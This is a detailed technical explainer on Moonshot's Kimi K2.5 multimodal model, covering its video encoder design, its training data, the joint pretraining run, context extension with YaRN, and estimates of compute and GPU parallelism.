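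Once the patches are in a row, the encoder needs another way to identify which ones were neighbours in the picture. SigLIP learns a vector for each position in a fixed grid and adds it to the patch at that position. MoonViT keeps these vectors and resizes the grid by interpolation to fit each image. According to *Kimi-VL Technical Report*, the interpolated vectors work less well as images get larger, so Moonshot also added two-dimensional rotary position embedding.

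Inside each attention head, this method treats the 72 numbers of each query and key as 36 pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair. The angle of rotation grows with the patch's column for half of the pairs and with its row for the other half. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how many rows and columns separate the two patches. The fastest pairs turn by one radian per patch and the slowest by about 1/6,000 of a radian, which lets the heads distinguish both small and large distances.

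### Four frames at a time

MoonViT-3D processes up to four consecutive video frames together. It puts their patches into one sequence, so a patch can exchange information with any other patch in those frames, including the one at the same spot a moment later. Encoding each frame as a separate picture is the simplest way to handle video, but the token count then grows quickly.

The encoder uses the same weights for video as for still images. It marks the order of the frames by adding one of four fixed vectors to each patch, depending on which frame the patch came from. The code in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, skips this step for a single image.

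After the last layer, the encoder averages over time. If *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the vectors at the same patch position in the four frames, the output for that position is

*z* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄) / 4.

The two-by-two merging and the projector follow as usual, so K2 receives the same number of tokens for four frames as for one picture of the same size. Moonshot's video-preparation code, also on Hugging Face, inserts the starting time of each group of frames as text before the group.

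A plain average adds no weights and leaves a single image unchanged. This suits Moonshot's aim of having the encoder apply what it learns from images to video, which it processes with the same network.

### What averaging may lose

An average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so if the encoder processed each frame separately, a clip of a ball rolling to the right would produce the same average as the clip played backwards. Brief events would also be diluted, because a number that appears in one of four frames would contribute only a quarter of the average at its position.

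The attention across frames is meant to prevent this. Because each patch can use the other frames and their time vectors before the averaging, the encoder can encode "moving right" in the vectors of all four frames, and the average will keep it. *Kimi K2.5* states that the temporal attention improves understanding of fast motion and visual effects. It does not compare results with and without the attention, or with and without the averaging, and the video benchmark scores it cites reflect the whole model.

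There is also little outside evidence. *xGen-MM-Vid (BLIP-3-Video)* (2024) compared ways of condensing a video and found that learned pooling, in which a small network selects what to keep, did better than a fixed rule. But its fixed rule combined tokens from separately encoded frames, whereas MoonViT-3D exchanges information between frames first, so the loss could be larger there than in K2.5.

In *VideoChat3*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same design as Moonshot for an open model with four billion parameters: groups of four frames, joint attention and pooling over time. They argue that neighbouring frames are largely redundant, and that the usual alternative of sampling fewer frames discards motion before the model processes the video. This is a fair point in favour of Moonshot's design, because in practice the alternative to averaging frames is often to leave them out.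 VideoChat3 outperforms open models of its size or larger, but it was also trained on three million new examples, so its scores don't show how much the pooling helps or hurts.

### A video of 2,048 frames

For its long-video tests, Moonshot took 2,048 evenly spaced frames from each video at a resolution of 448. If the frames are square, each takes up 256 tokens.

| | Tokens for the video | Share of a 262,144-token context |
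|---|---|---|
| Every frame separate | 2,048 × 256 = 524,288 | 200% |
| Averaged in fours | 512 × 256 = 131,072 | 50% |

K2.5's context window of 256K tokens has to hold the video, the question and the answer. Without averaging, the video alone would fill two windows, and with averaging in pairs it would still fill one. Averaging in fours leaves half the window free, which is enough for the 512 timestamps and the 64,000 tokens that Moonshot allowed for the model's reasoning and answer.

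Moonshot doesn't say whether 448 refers to a square frame, and most videos are wide. If 448 is the length of the longer side, a widescreen frame measures 448 by 252 pixels and becomes 144 tokens. The totals are then about 295,000 tokens without averaging and 74,000 with it, and again only the second fits.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument about redundant frames. Spread over a one-hour film, 2,048 frames are 1.8 seconds apart, so each group of four covers about seven seconds. Many groups will include a cut, and the encoder will average two unrelated pictures. Frames that far apart can also miss fast motion, which attention can't recover.

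In the short-video tests, Moonshot used 128 frames at a resolution of up to 896. A square frame of that size takes 1,024 tokens, so without averaging the video would take about 131,000 tokens and still fit in the context window. Because images and video share the encoder's weights, Moonshot could have rerun these tests with every frame entered as a separate image. This would have been an easy way to get a rough estimate of how much the averaging hurts performance. The estimate would have been rough because the model had learned to process video in groups of four frames.

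### Contrastive and caption training

The encoder learned to see in several rounds of training with two different losses. SigLIP's is a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for telling matching pairs of images and texts from mismatched ones. One encoder turns each image into a vector and another does the same for each text. As *BiCLIP* (2026) sets out the method, the score for image *j* and text *k* is

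*s* = *a* (*i*ⱼ · *t*ₖ) + *b*,

where *i*ⱼ and *t*ₖ are the two vectors, and *a* and *b* are learned numbers. A sigmoid function converts the score into a probability that the two belong together, and the loss penalises wrong answers in either direction.

Older contrastive methods normalise each image-text score against all the others in the batch. SigLIP judges separately whether each image and text match, which makes very large batches easier to handle. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) tested batches of up to a million pairs and found that about 32,000 were enough. A batch of that size contains roughly a billion image-text combinations, of which only 32,000 are true matches.

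A caption loss asks for more detail. It is the next-token loss of ordinary pretraining, applied to the text that accompanies an image:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*w*ₙ | image, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁).

For example, an image might show a shop sign with opening hours. To match the image with the right text in a batch, the encoder may only need to detect that it shows a shop sign. But if the language model has to write out all the text on the sign, it will get the hours wrong unless the encoder has preserved the digits. Caption training is also closer to the encoder's eventual use, which is to give a language model information for writing text.

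### What changed between Kimi-VL and K2.5

Moonshot used both losses for Kimi-VL's encoder, giving the caption loss twice the weight of the contrastive one. For K2.5 it kept only the caption loss.

| | Kimi-VL | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | SigLIP-SO-400M | SigLIP |
| Main stage | 2 trillion tokens | about 1 trillion tokens |
| Loss | Contrastive and caption | Caption only |
| Captions predicted by | A tiny language model | Moonlight, 16 billion parameters |
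| Visual data | Images | Images and video |
| Second stage | 100 billion tokens; encoder and projector | "Very short"; projector only |

In both cases the target texts included descriptions from web pages, machine-written captions, the coordinates of objects and the text visible in an image.

*Kimi K2.5* doesn't explain why Moonshot dropped the contrastive loss, but two papers from 2025 support the decision. *OpenVision* trained encoders with both contrastive and captioning losses, and found that removing the captioning loss lowered performance on most multimodal benchmarks. Its successor, *OpenVision 2*, instead removed the text encoder and the contrastive loss, and found that captioning alone could rival contrastive methods with much less computation and memory.

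Not everyone made the same choice. The Keye-VL 1.5 team kept the SigLIP loss, and SigLIP's text encoder, when it adapted the image encoder to native resolution. Moonshot also benefited from contrastive training even though it did none for K2.5, because SigLIP's weights already contained the results. (For Kimi K3, Moonshot trained an encoder from random weights, according to Hugging Face's *MoonViT-V2*.)

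### A small language model as a stand-in

Training the encoder on the caption loss requires running every example through a language model and passing the error signal back through that model to the encoder. Moonshot used Moonlight, which has 2.8 billion active parameters, instead of K2, which has 32.6 billion.

Moonshot describes this stage as updating only MoonViT-3D. Passing a token forwards and backwards through a language model with fixed weights takes about four operations per active weight, so a trillion tokens would take 1.1 × 10²² operations with Moonlight and 1.3 × 10²³ with K2. Using Moonlight therefore saved the equivalent of about 4% of the computation used to pretrain K2, a modest but worthwhile amount.

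Memory probably mattered more. At 16 bits per weight, Moonlight takes up 32 gigabytes and fits on a single H800 GPU, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. K2 takes up about 2 terabytes, so just holding its weights requires at least 26 of these GPUs. A small stand-in makes it much simpler to run many copies of the training side by side or repeat a run that went wrong.

ByteDance found that training the encoder against a frozen language model made Seed1.5-VL worse, perhaps by distorting the encoder's perception. Moonshot did something similar in this stage for about a trillion tokens, with a language model that K2.5 would not use. The situations differ, since ByteDance's encoder had already finished its own training, while this stage was MoonViT-3D's main training. Moonshot doesn't report testing an alternative, but the long joint training of encoder and language model that followed could have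 corrected any such distortion.

Moving the encoder from Moonlight to K2 required a new projector because the two models use token vectors of different lengths. In the short second stage, Moonshot connected the encoder to K2 and trained only the projector, as ByteDance and the Qwen team had done. The aim was to keep an untrained projector's meaningless vectors from disturbing K2's weights at the start of joint training.

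## The text, image and video data

After connecting the encoder to K2, Moonshot trained the two together on a mix of text, images and video. The Kimi Team's paper, *Kimi K2.5*, describes this mix in about a page. It names the kinds of data and the purpose of each, but gives almost no quantities.

### Text, with more code

The text comes from the same four areas as K2's: web text, code, mathematics and knowledge. Moonshot prepared most of it with the methods it had used for K2.

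The main change is a larger share of code, with many more whole repositories, meaning all the files of a software project. A model can learn to write a function from a single file, but other files in the project may use that function, and anyone who changes it has to find them all.

Moonshot also expanded its collection of issues, code reviews and commit histories. For example, an issue might describe a program that crashes on empty files, the commit history would contain the fix, and the review would contain a colleague's request for a test. This is close to the work of a coding agent, which has to turn a complaint into a fix. Moonshot also added documents about code from PDFs and web pages.

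Moonshot also introduced "unique tokens", presumably text that K2 hadn't trained on, and capped the number of passes over each source. With a cap of four, for example, a source of 50 billion tokens could supply at most 200 billion. Moonshot doesn't say what the cap is or whether it includes passes made during K2's pretraining. If the cap excludes those passes, K2.5 could have trained on some texts twice as often as the cap suggests.

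### Rewording instead of repeating

A model doesn't absorb all the facts in a reference text from one pass. Further passes help less and less, and the model may begin to memorise the wording. For K2, Moonshot dealt with this by having a language model reword the text, a method it calls rephrasing. *Kimi K2* sets out the steps for long documents:

1. A program splits the document into pieces, of 256 tokens in the paper's diagram.
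2. A language model rewrites the pieces in order, using the surrounding text as context. The prompts ask for different styles and perspectives.
3. The program joins the rewritten pieces into a full document.
4. A check compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source.

Rewriting a long document in pieces helps preserve details, because language models tend to shorten it when they rewrite it all at once. For mathematics, Moonshot rewrote good material in the style of study notes and translated texts from other languages into English.

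To test rephrasing, the Kimi Team continued training an early K2 checkpoint on wiki text in three ways. It then measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76 |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.39 |
| Ten rephrasings | 1 | 28.94 |

If the rephrasings were about as long as the original, all three runs used about the same amount of text. Most of the improvement, 3.6 of the 5.2 points, came from replacing the original with a single reworded version. Assuming the second run left out the original, the model still trained on one text ten times, so variety can't explain this part of the improvement. Perhaps the rewording made the facts plainer.

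Only the other 1.6 points measure the benefit of variety, which was the main argument for rephrasing. SimpleQA has about 4,300 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and some of this gain could be chance. Moonshot also didn't use the best-scoring recipe at scale, because it rephrased each of K2's large knowledge collections at most twice.

The new text in K2.5's training data probably includes rephrased material, since most of the methods carried over from K2. The Kimi Team doesn't mention rephrasing in its account of K2.5's data, and the amount is unknown.

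### Seven kinds of visual data

Moonshot sorts its visual data into seven categories. It has published no samples, so the examples below only illustrate its descriptions.

| Category | One training example | Intended ability |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | A photograph, then "Yellow tram on a steep street" | Connecting images with words |
| Interleaved | A bicycle-repair tutorial with a picture after each step | Using several images and a longer context |
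| OCR | A scanned contract, then its full text | Reading many languages, dense layouts and multi-page documents |
| Knowledge | A physics chapter with its diagrams in place | Reasoning about figures |
| Perception | A street scene, then the coordinates of a box around the bus | Locating things precisely |
| Video | A cooking video, then a timed list of events | Following long videos and brief movements |
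| Agent | A task and a screenshot, then the next click | Operating software |

As in the encoder's caption training, the more detail the text contains, the more the model has to extract from the picture.

### Captions, and why Moonshot limits synthetic ones

When it describes this data, the Kimi Team cites the public datasets LAION-5B and DataComp for captions, and Multimodal C4 and OBELICS for interleaved pages. It doesn't say that it trained on any of them, but they are examples of such data.

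A typical caption example is a web image with its alt text, the description that a browser shows when it can't load the picture. *LAION-5B* (2022) collected such pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discarded texts of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes. It then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match, to remove the pairs that matched least well. That step reduced the number of pairs from about 50 billion (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024) to 5.85 billion. DataComp collected pairs in a similar way and turned the filtering into a competition, in which entrants try to select better training data from the same raw pool.

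Alt text is often vague or incomplete. A synthetic caption, which a model writes from the image, can list everything in the picture in fluent sentences. But Moonshot set "strict limits" on synthetic captions to reduce hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the image.

A captioning model might mention a kettle when describing a kitchen because most kitchens have one. If the picture has no kettle, the training loss still rewards K2.5 for predicting the word. After many such examples, K2.5 would learn to name likely objects without evidence from the image. Human captions contain mistakes too, but a captioning model tends to repeat the same kind of mistake across millions of images.

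Moonshot also uses text reworded by a model, but a program can compare that text with the original. Checking a caption requires a model that can interpret the image reliably, and that model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the caption. Moonshot doesn't state the size of its limit on model-written captions or report an experiment supporting it.

### Web pages, documents and video

Interleaved data keep images in their place within a longer text. *OBELICS* (2023) presents a dataset of 141 million web pages with 353 million images and 115 billion text tokens, an average of 2.5 images and about 800 text tokens per page. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) lists three benefits of training on such pages: the model gets better at learning from examples in its prompt, learns to handle any number of images, and sees a much wider range of text than captions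 provide.

Web pages also need filtering. *VL-GPT* (2023), which describes an earlier vision-language model, dropped items from Multimodal C4 whose image and text matched poorly. It also discarded 80% of the OBELICS sequences that had only one image, so that a larger share of the training sequences would have several.

In an OCR example, the target text can include the layout as well as the words. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes targets written in a form of HTML that includes the coordinates of each element on the page. To predict such a target, the model has to identify the captions and match them to their pictures.

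Moonshot's knowledge data consist of academic material that it processed with layout parsers, programs that identify the columns, headings and figures on a page. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* describes a similar process, in which the developers converted academic PDFs to plain text, put the figures back in their original positions, and removed garbled characters and broken images.

Moonshot says its video data is meant to help the model understand hour-long videos and perceive space and time in detail, but it doesn't say how the data is formatted. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a format that splits each video into 15-second clips and pairs each clip with a caption, so an hour of video becomes a sequence of 240 captioned clips.

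### Code with its screenshot

Moonshot also included many examples that pair code with a picture of what it produces. The code may be HTML, React (a library for building web interfaces) or SVG (a text format for drawings). In SVG, `<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="red"/>` draws a red circle with a radius of 40, centred 50 units from the left and top. To predict that line from the picture, the model has to estimate the circle's position, size and colour.

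These pairs are easy to make because a program can run existing code in a browser and save a screenshot. They also avoid the problem with synthetic captions, since the picture is exactly what the code draws.

However, different code can produce identical pictures. A web page may contain invisible comments or arbitrary variable names that no model could infer from a screenshot, and next-token training penalises the model for failing to predict them. The pairs train the model to turn designs into code only if the screenshot comes before the code. Moonshot doesn't state which comes first, or test how much these pairs contribute.

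### Problems made from academic material

For science and mathematics, Moonshot searched the web for problems from school to university level. Much of the useful material it found explained a topic without asking a question, so a language model turned it into problems. Moonshot used in-context learning for this, putting a few finished examples in the prompt for the model to follow.

A textbook might show a circuit with a 6-volt battery and a 3-ohm resistor, and explain that the current is 2 amperes. The language model could turn this into the question "What current flows through the circuit?", with the answer and the working. K2.5 then has to take the two values from the diagram and calculate the current, rather than read it in the explanation.

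The conversion fails if the new question repeats the values in the diagram, because K2.5 can then answer without using the diagram. The Qwen team screened its fine-tuning data for such questions, but Moonshot doesn't describe a similar check for this corpus. The rewriting model can also introduce errors by misreading the source or attaching the wrong answer.

### Screenshots and actions

The agent data consist of screenshots and action sequences from desktop computers, phones and websites, including demonstrations annotated by people. A sequence might begin with the task "make the title bold" and a screenshot of a text editor, followed by a double-click on the title, a new screenshot with the title selected, and a click on the bold button. The model can learn to recognise a button from a single screenshot, and a sequence can also teach it when to press the button and what should happen next.

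Moonshot doesn't describe the format of the actions. The Qwen team converted its sequences into function calls, so a click became a short command with coordinates. Some of its sequences came from public data, and an agent program generated others in virtual environments.

A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes 2,691 tokens, so two don't fit in the 4,096-token windows used in the main training stage. Moonshot must have shrunk the screenshots, split the longer sequences or kept them for the later long-context stage, but it doesn't say which.

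### Tracing outlines as text

Perception data usually mark an object with a point or a box. Moonshot added segmentation, the more precise task of marking exactly which pixels belong to an object. In *Towards Pixel-Level VLM Perception via Simple Points Prediction*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the language model write the outline as a list of coordinates, whereas many systems attach an additional network to draw the shape. In one example, the answer to "Where is the mouth?" is about 70 points, starting with [0.819, 0.453], where both numbers run from 0 to 1 across the image.

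The team, mostly from Moonshot, built a pipeline that makes these examples automatically:

1. One model finds an object and draws a box around it.
2. A second model marks the object's pixels.
3. An algorithm traces the edge of the marked area clockwise and drops points that add little detail.
4. A vision-language model can add a description of the object.

The clockwise order is essential. When the researchers trained a model on points in other orders, it produced chaotic or repeated points that didn't form a usable outline.

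The number of points also affects how well an outline fits. The researchers scored each outline by its overlap with the correct shape, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Outlines of about 78 tokens were too crude and scored 35.6. The best results came at about 221 tokens, and at 859 the score fell to 72.5 because errors build up in long lists of points. A single outline also can't represent a hole, so the method has trouble with objects such as doughnuts.

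The evidence for including outlines in pretraining is mixed. Song and colleagues tested this on two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Kimi-VL. Training on automatically labelled outlines before fine-tuning raised the overlap score by 4.2 to 5.3 points on three test sets. With reinforcement learning added after fine-tuning, the differences were +3.3, −0.8 and +0.8 points. K2.5 also went through reinforcement learning, so the outlines in its pretraining data may have added little to its final segmentation ability. They could have improved its perception more generally, but the study didn't test that.

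### What Moonshot has not disclosed

Moonshot doesn't say how many tokens each category contributed, or what share of the 15 trillion came from images and video. A vision ratio of 10% did best in its small experiment, and the Kimi Team calls the ratio in its final strategy "moderate". K2.5 would have trained on 1.5 trillion vision tokens at a ratio of 10%, or 3 trillion at 20%.

Moonshot also doesn't name its sources or explain what rights it has to use them. NVIDIA's model card for Kimi K2.5 lists the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". The weights come with a modified MIT licence, which covers use of the model but not the rights to the data.

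Other developers have disclosed more about their data. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) names public datasets for captions, web pages and video, and *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports an OCR collection of 220 million images. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) reuses about 85 million image-text pairs, for which its developers had already published statistics by source.

Naming data sources lets other people find problems in them. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that researchers estimated LAION-5B contained 700 million duplicate images, and that others found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it. The organisation behind the dataset then released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. Nobody outside Moonshot can search K2.5's corpus in this way, and photographers and publishers can't check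 whether it contains their work.

K2.5's visual training data may contain benchmark questions. The Kimi Team says it filtered and deduplicated all its visual data, but it doesn't mention removing test questions, and deduplication can leave one copy of a question in the corpus. The risk is highest for science and mathematics problems, because Moonshot searched for them online, and two of the tests it reports, MathVision and MMMU, draw on competitions, college exams and textbooks. Outsiders can test K2.5 on newly written questions, but they can't determine how much of its score on the older tests comes from memorization.

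The missing quantities also make it hard to explain K2.5's strengths. If it reads documents better than another model, the reason could be early fusion, the encoder or more OCR data. To tell which, a researcher would need to know at least how much OCR data each model was trained on.

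## The training run on 15 trillion mixed tokens

Moonshot used this data in joint pre-training, where it trained the vision encoder and the language model together. This was by far the longest stage of K2.5's training. Moonshot then used a stage called mid-training to teach the model to handle much longer documents and videos.

### Starting from a nearly finished K2

Moonshot started the joint stage from a copy of K2 saved shortly before pretraining finished, which *Kimi K2.5* calls a "near-end" checkpoint. The paper doesn't say how many tokens K2 had processed by then. The published K2-Base also went through K2's final phases, so it is presumably a slightly later version.

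Moonshot doesn't explain this choice, but the learning rate is a likely reason. K2's rate was falling along a cosine curve by then. It was about a quarter of its peak after 14 trillion tokens and a tenth after 15.5 trillion, and the final phase lowered it to 3.5% of its peak. At a low rate, each training step changes the model only a little, which is good for finishing a model but less suitable for teaching it to use a new kind of input.

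Moonshot could either raise the learning rate again, which usually makes a model worse for a while, or keep it low and train on 15 trillion tokens in small steps. Starting from a point slightly before the end of K2's training would make the increase smaller. The paper doesn't give the learning rate for the joint stage, so outsiders can't tell which option Moonshot chose.

### What one training step changes

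Each sequence in the joint stage had 4,096 tokens, as in most of K2's pretraining. If Moonshot also kept K2's batch size of 67 million tokens, each step processed 16,384 sequences and the stage took about 224,000 steps.

Suppose a sequence contains a scanned receipt followed by its text. The encoder and projector turn the scan into vectors, and the language model uses them to predict each token of the text. The training program then works backwards from the prediction errors to compute how each weight contributed to them, first in the language model, then in the projector, and finally in the encoder. If the model predicts a price incorrectly, the correction can change both how the encoder represents digits and how the language model uses that representation. A sequence without images changes only the language model.

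K2.5 learns to predict only the text tokens, because it outputs only text and an image vector has no vocabulary entry to compare a prediction with. The 15 trillion tokens therefore contain fewer than 15 trillion prediction targets. At a vision ratio of 10%, for example, there would be at most 13.5 trillion.

Sequences of 4,096 tokens also limited the images and video Moonshot could use. An image at the 16,384-patch limit of K2.5's released image processor becomes 4,096 tokens, so it would fill a sequence and leave no room for a caption. Sixty-four video frames of 448 by 448 pixels would also fill one. In this stage, the model could learn to read a page or follow a short clip, but not to connect the beginning and end of a long video.

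The data loader assembles sequences during training, so Moonshot could adjust the data mix without preparing the files again. It also makes random changes to images and text. When it changes an image's geometry, it has to update any coordinates in the text. For example, if it crops 100 pixels from the left, a box that started at pixel 300 must now start at 200. The loader also controls its random choices so that, after an interruption, training resumes with exactly the data sequence it would otherwise have used. Machines are bound to fail during a run this long, and without this feature the model might skip or repeat some data.

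### Longer documents and YaRN

In mid-training, Moonshot switched to higher-quality data and increased the sequence length from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens. It trained the model in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens and then on 200 billion. If each stage used a single sequence length, the model trained on about 15 million of the shorter sequences and 760,000 of the longer ones.

Moonshot trained K2.5 on almost twelve times as many tokens in long context windows as it had used for K2, and the finished model's context window was twice as long.

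A model can't switch directly from a context of 4,096 tokens to one of 262,144 because of how it represents positions. K2 uses a one-dimensional version of the rotary method used in the vision encoder. Each attention head rotates 32 pairs of numbers, each by a fixed angle per token, so some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly.

Over 4,096 tokens, a fast pair makes many full turns, so the model trains on every angle. A slow pair might make only half a turn. In a sequence 64 times as long, it would make 32 turns and reach angles the model had never trained on. Rotating all pairs 64 times more slowly would avoid this, but neighbouring tokens would then have almost identical angles in every pair, and the model would have trouble telling their order.

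YaRN treats the pairs differently according to their speed. Let *r* be the number of turns a pair makes over the original window, and *s* the factor by which the window grows. YaRN multiplies the pair's speed by

*g* + (1 − *g*) / *s*.

With the method's usual settings, *g* is 1 for pairs with more than 32 turns and 0 for pairs with fewer than one. In between, it is (*r* − 1) / 31. For a 64-fold extension, this gives:

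| Turns over 4,096 tokens | *g* | New speed, as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 | 0.23 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.6% |

The fast pair still distinguishes neighbouring tokens exactly as before, while the slow pair now makes its half turn over the full 262,144 tokens. YaRN also multiplies the attention logits by about two for a 64-fold extension. Without this correction, the softmax would spread attention too thinly across the many more tokens in a long document.

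The model still needs some training to adjust to the new speeds. Moonshot extended the window in two eightfold steps, from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and then to 262,144. The Kimi Team writes that the stage brought significant improvements in understanding long texts and videos, but gives no scores from before and after. The size of the improvements is therefore unknown, as is how much of them came from the better data.

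### Counting the tokens

The Kimi Team writes that K2.5's pretraining processed "approximately 15T tokens across three stages", but its own table of the stages adds up to more:

1 trillion (encoder) + 15 trillion (joint) + 0.7 trillion (mid-training) = 16.7 trillion.

The simplest explanation is that the 15 trillion covers only the joint stage, not the two smaller ones. Elsewhere the paper states that the joint stage alone ran over an "additional 15T vision-text tokens". If 15 trillion were the total for all three stages, the joint stage would have used only 13.3 trillion.

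The language model in K2.5 processed about 15.7 trillion of these tokens, because the encoder's main training used Moonlight instead. Including K2's pretraining, the total is roughly 31 trillion.

### Was this early fusion?

Moonshot presents K2.5 as an application of its experiment on when to add images, in which the model that trained on images from the start did best. The Kimi Team writes that it kept the mix of text and images at "a constant ratio throughout the entire training process", but that can only be true of the joint training. The language model had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens of pure text, about half of its pretraining total, before it trained on any images.

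| | Images begin after | Vision ratio from then on | Vision share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, early run | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Experiment, mid run | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| K2.5, counting only joint training | 0% | *r*, undisclosed | *r* |
| K2.5, counting K2's pretraining too | about 50% | *r*, undisclosed | about *r* / 2 |

Counting K2's training as well, K2.5 looks like the experiment's mid run. The match would be almost exact if the undisclosed share of image tokens in the joint stage was 20%. The mid run did worse than the early one in all three vision categories, so, taken strictly, the experiment favours starting again from random weights with images in the mix. That doesn't show Moonshot should have done so, because it already had K2, and a new model with as much total training would have taken about twice as much compute as the joint stage.

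The experiment does offer some support for a narrower decision, which was to mix in images from the first step of training on about 15 trillion more tokens, as in the early run. Moonshot could instead have trained mostly on text and added a dense block of images at the end. The evidence is still indirect, because the joint stage started with a model already strongly shaped by training on text.

The experiment also suggests that K2's text abilities should have dipped when images were added to the training data. Moonshot hasn't published learning curves for the joint stage, so we don't know whether they did. If so, the model had 15 trillion tokens in which to recover, and the short projector stage beforehand may have made the change less abrupt.

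The best argument for Moonshot's description is that images were present at a constant ratio throughout a very long stage. K2.5's joint training was about seven times as long as all of Qwen3-VL's stages combined and almost five times as long as Seed1.5-VL's. It made up about half of the model's training, so the images were hardly a late addition. Meta's test of "vision laziness" was also more extreme, because its most text-heavy model had four times as much earlier text as mixed data, whereas K2.5 had about equal amounts. "Joint training for the second half" would be a fair description of K2.5, while "early fusion" is accurate only if you count from the start of the joint stage.

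In its launch post, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot goes further and claims that at scale the trade-off between vision and text "disappears" and the two improve together. To test this, Moonshot would need to train the same K2 checkpoint on 15 trillion tokens of text alone and compare the results. It reports no such run, even on a smaller scale. K2.5 may well be better at text than K2, but it also trained on trillions of new text tokens with more code. Without the comparison, nobody can tell whether the images helped, had no effect or made the model slightly worse.

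### How much computation it took

The usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token consists of two for the forward pass, which makes the prediction, and four for the backward pass, which works out the corrections. For the joint stage this gives

6 × 32.6 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Moonshot hasn't published its own figure. The same formula gives the following estimates for the other stages, with one exception. The estimate for the encoder stage uses four operations per Moonlight weight because those weights stayed fixed.

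| Stage | Tokens | Operations (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| K2's pretraining | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 |
| Encoder training with Moonlight | 1 trillion | 0.01 |
| Joint pre-training | 15 trillion | 2.9 |
| Mid-training | 0.7 trillion | 0.14 |
| Sum | | about 6.1 |

The formula omits the comparisons between tokens in attention, which take more arithmetic per token as sequences get longer. K2's dimensions imply that these comparisons add about 8% to the arithmetic per token in a 4,096-token sequence. In a single document of 262,144 tokens, they would take five times as much arithmetic as the weights do. Including them brings the total to about 6.8 × 10²⁴, assuming all the long sequences were single documents.

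Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models, estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and rates the estimate "Likely". That is 1.2 × 10²⁴ more than the simple formula gives for K2's pretraining. Epoch may have added the difference to account for K2 Thinking's later training. It also estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3 and, much more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. By these figures, K2.5 took almost twice as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 and about a tenth as much as GPT-5.

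The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and K2.5's pretraining used less than that. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count toward the total, but K2.5 would exceed the threshold only if they used more computation than the whole joint stage.

The operations can also be converted into GPU time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an H800 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision and that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of this. Moonshot did K2's arithmetic at 16 bits, so the figure should apply. The joint stage would then have taken 2.4 to 5.5 million GPU-hours and, at their assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, cost about $3.5 million to $16 million.

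Such sums cover only part of the cost of developing a model. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the $4.6 million reported for K2 Thinking was "not an official number" and that much of the cost was research and experiments, according to Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for a minority of spending on research computation at other companies: 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

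### Spreading the model over 256 GPUs

Moonshot trained both K2 and K2.5 on H800 GPUs. The H800 matches the H100's peak speed but exchanges data with other GPUs more slowly. Each machine has eight GPUs and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, and the network between machines provides 400 gigabits per second for each GPU. NVIDIA reports that Moonshot used Megatron-LM, an open-source program for dividing large models among many GPUs.

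According to *Kimi K2*, the weights at 16 bits and their gradients at 32 bits need about 6 terabytes of memory, far more than one GPU's 80 gigabytes. Moonshot therefore splits each copy of the model across GPUs in two ways at once.

First, it cuts the stack of layers into 16 pipeline stages of about four layers each. Each batch goes through in small portions called micro-batches, so the first stage can start on the second micro-batch while the second stage works on the first. Later stages still have to wait at the start of the batch, and earlier stages at the end. To shorten these waits, each GPU holds several small groups of layers from different parts of the stack rather than one continuous block.

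Second, Moonshot divides each layer's 384 experts among 16 GPUs, so each GPU holds 24. When a router chooses eight experts for a token, the program sends the token's vector to the GPUs that hold those experts and collects the results.

One copy of the model needs 256 GPUs (16 stages times 16 groups of experts), or 32 nodes. Moonshot can add more copies, 32 nodes at a time. Each copy processes a different part of the batch, and the copies combine their gradients before updating the weights. They also divide the optimizer's running totals among themselves, so no copy has to store all of them.

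Moonshot divided the experts 16 ways partly because K2 has 64 attention heads instead of 128. While the GPUs exchange tokens for the experts, they can compute attention for another micro-batch, which hides the delay. With fewer heads, attention finishes sooner and hides less of it. Communication also takes longer with more GPUs, so Moonshot chose the smallest division that would work. It rejected DualPipe, DeepSeek's method for overlapping computation and communication, because it needs twice the memory for weights and gradients.

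The weights, gradients and optimizer state take up about 30 gigabytes on each GPU. The remaining memory is left for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass needs again. Because they don't all fit, Moonshot discards those that take little compute to recalculate, stores some others at 8 bits, and moves the rest to the node's CPU memory until the backward pass needs them.

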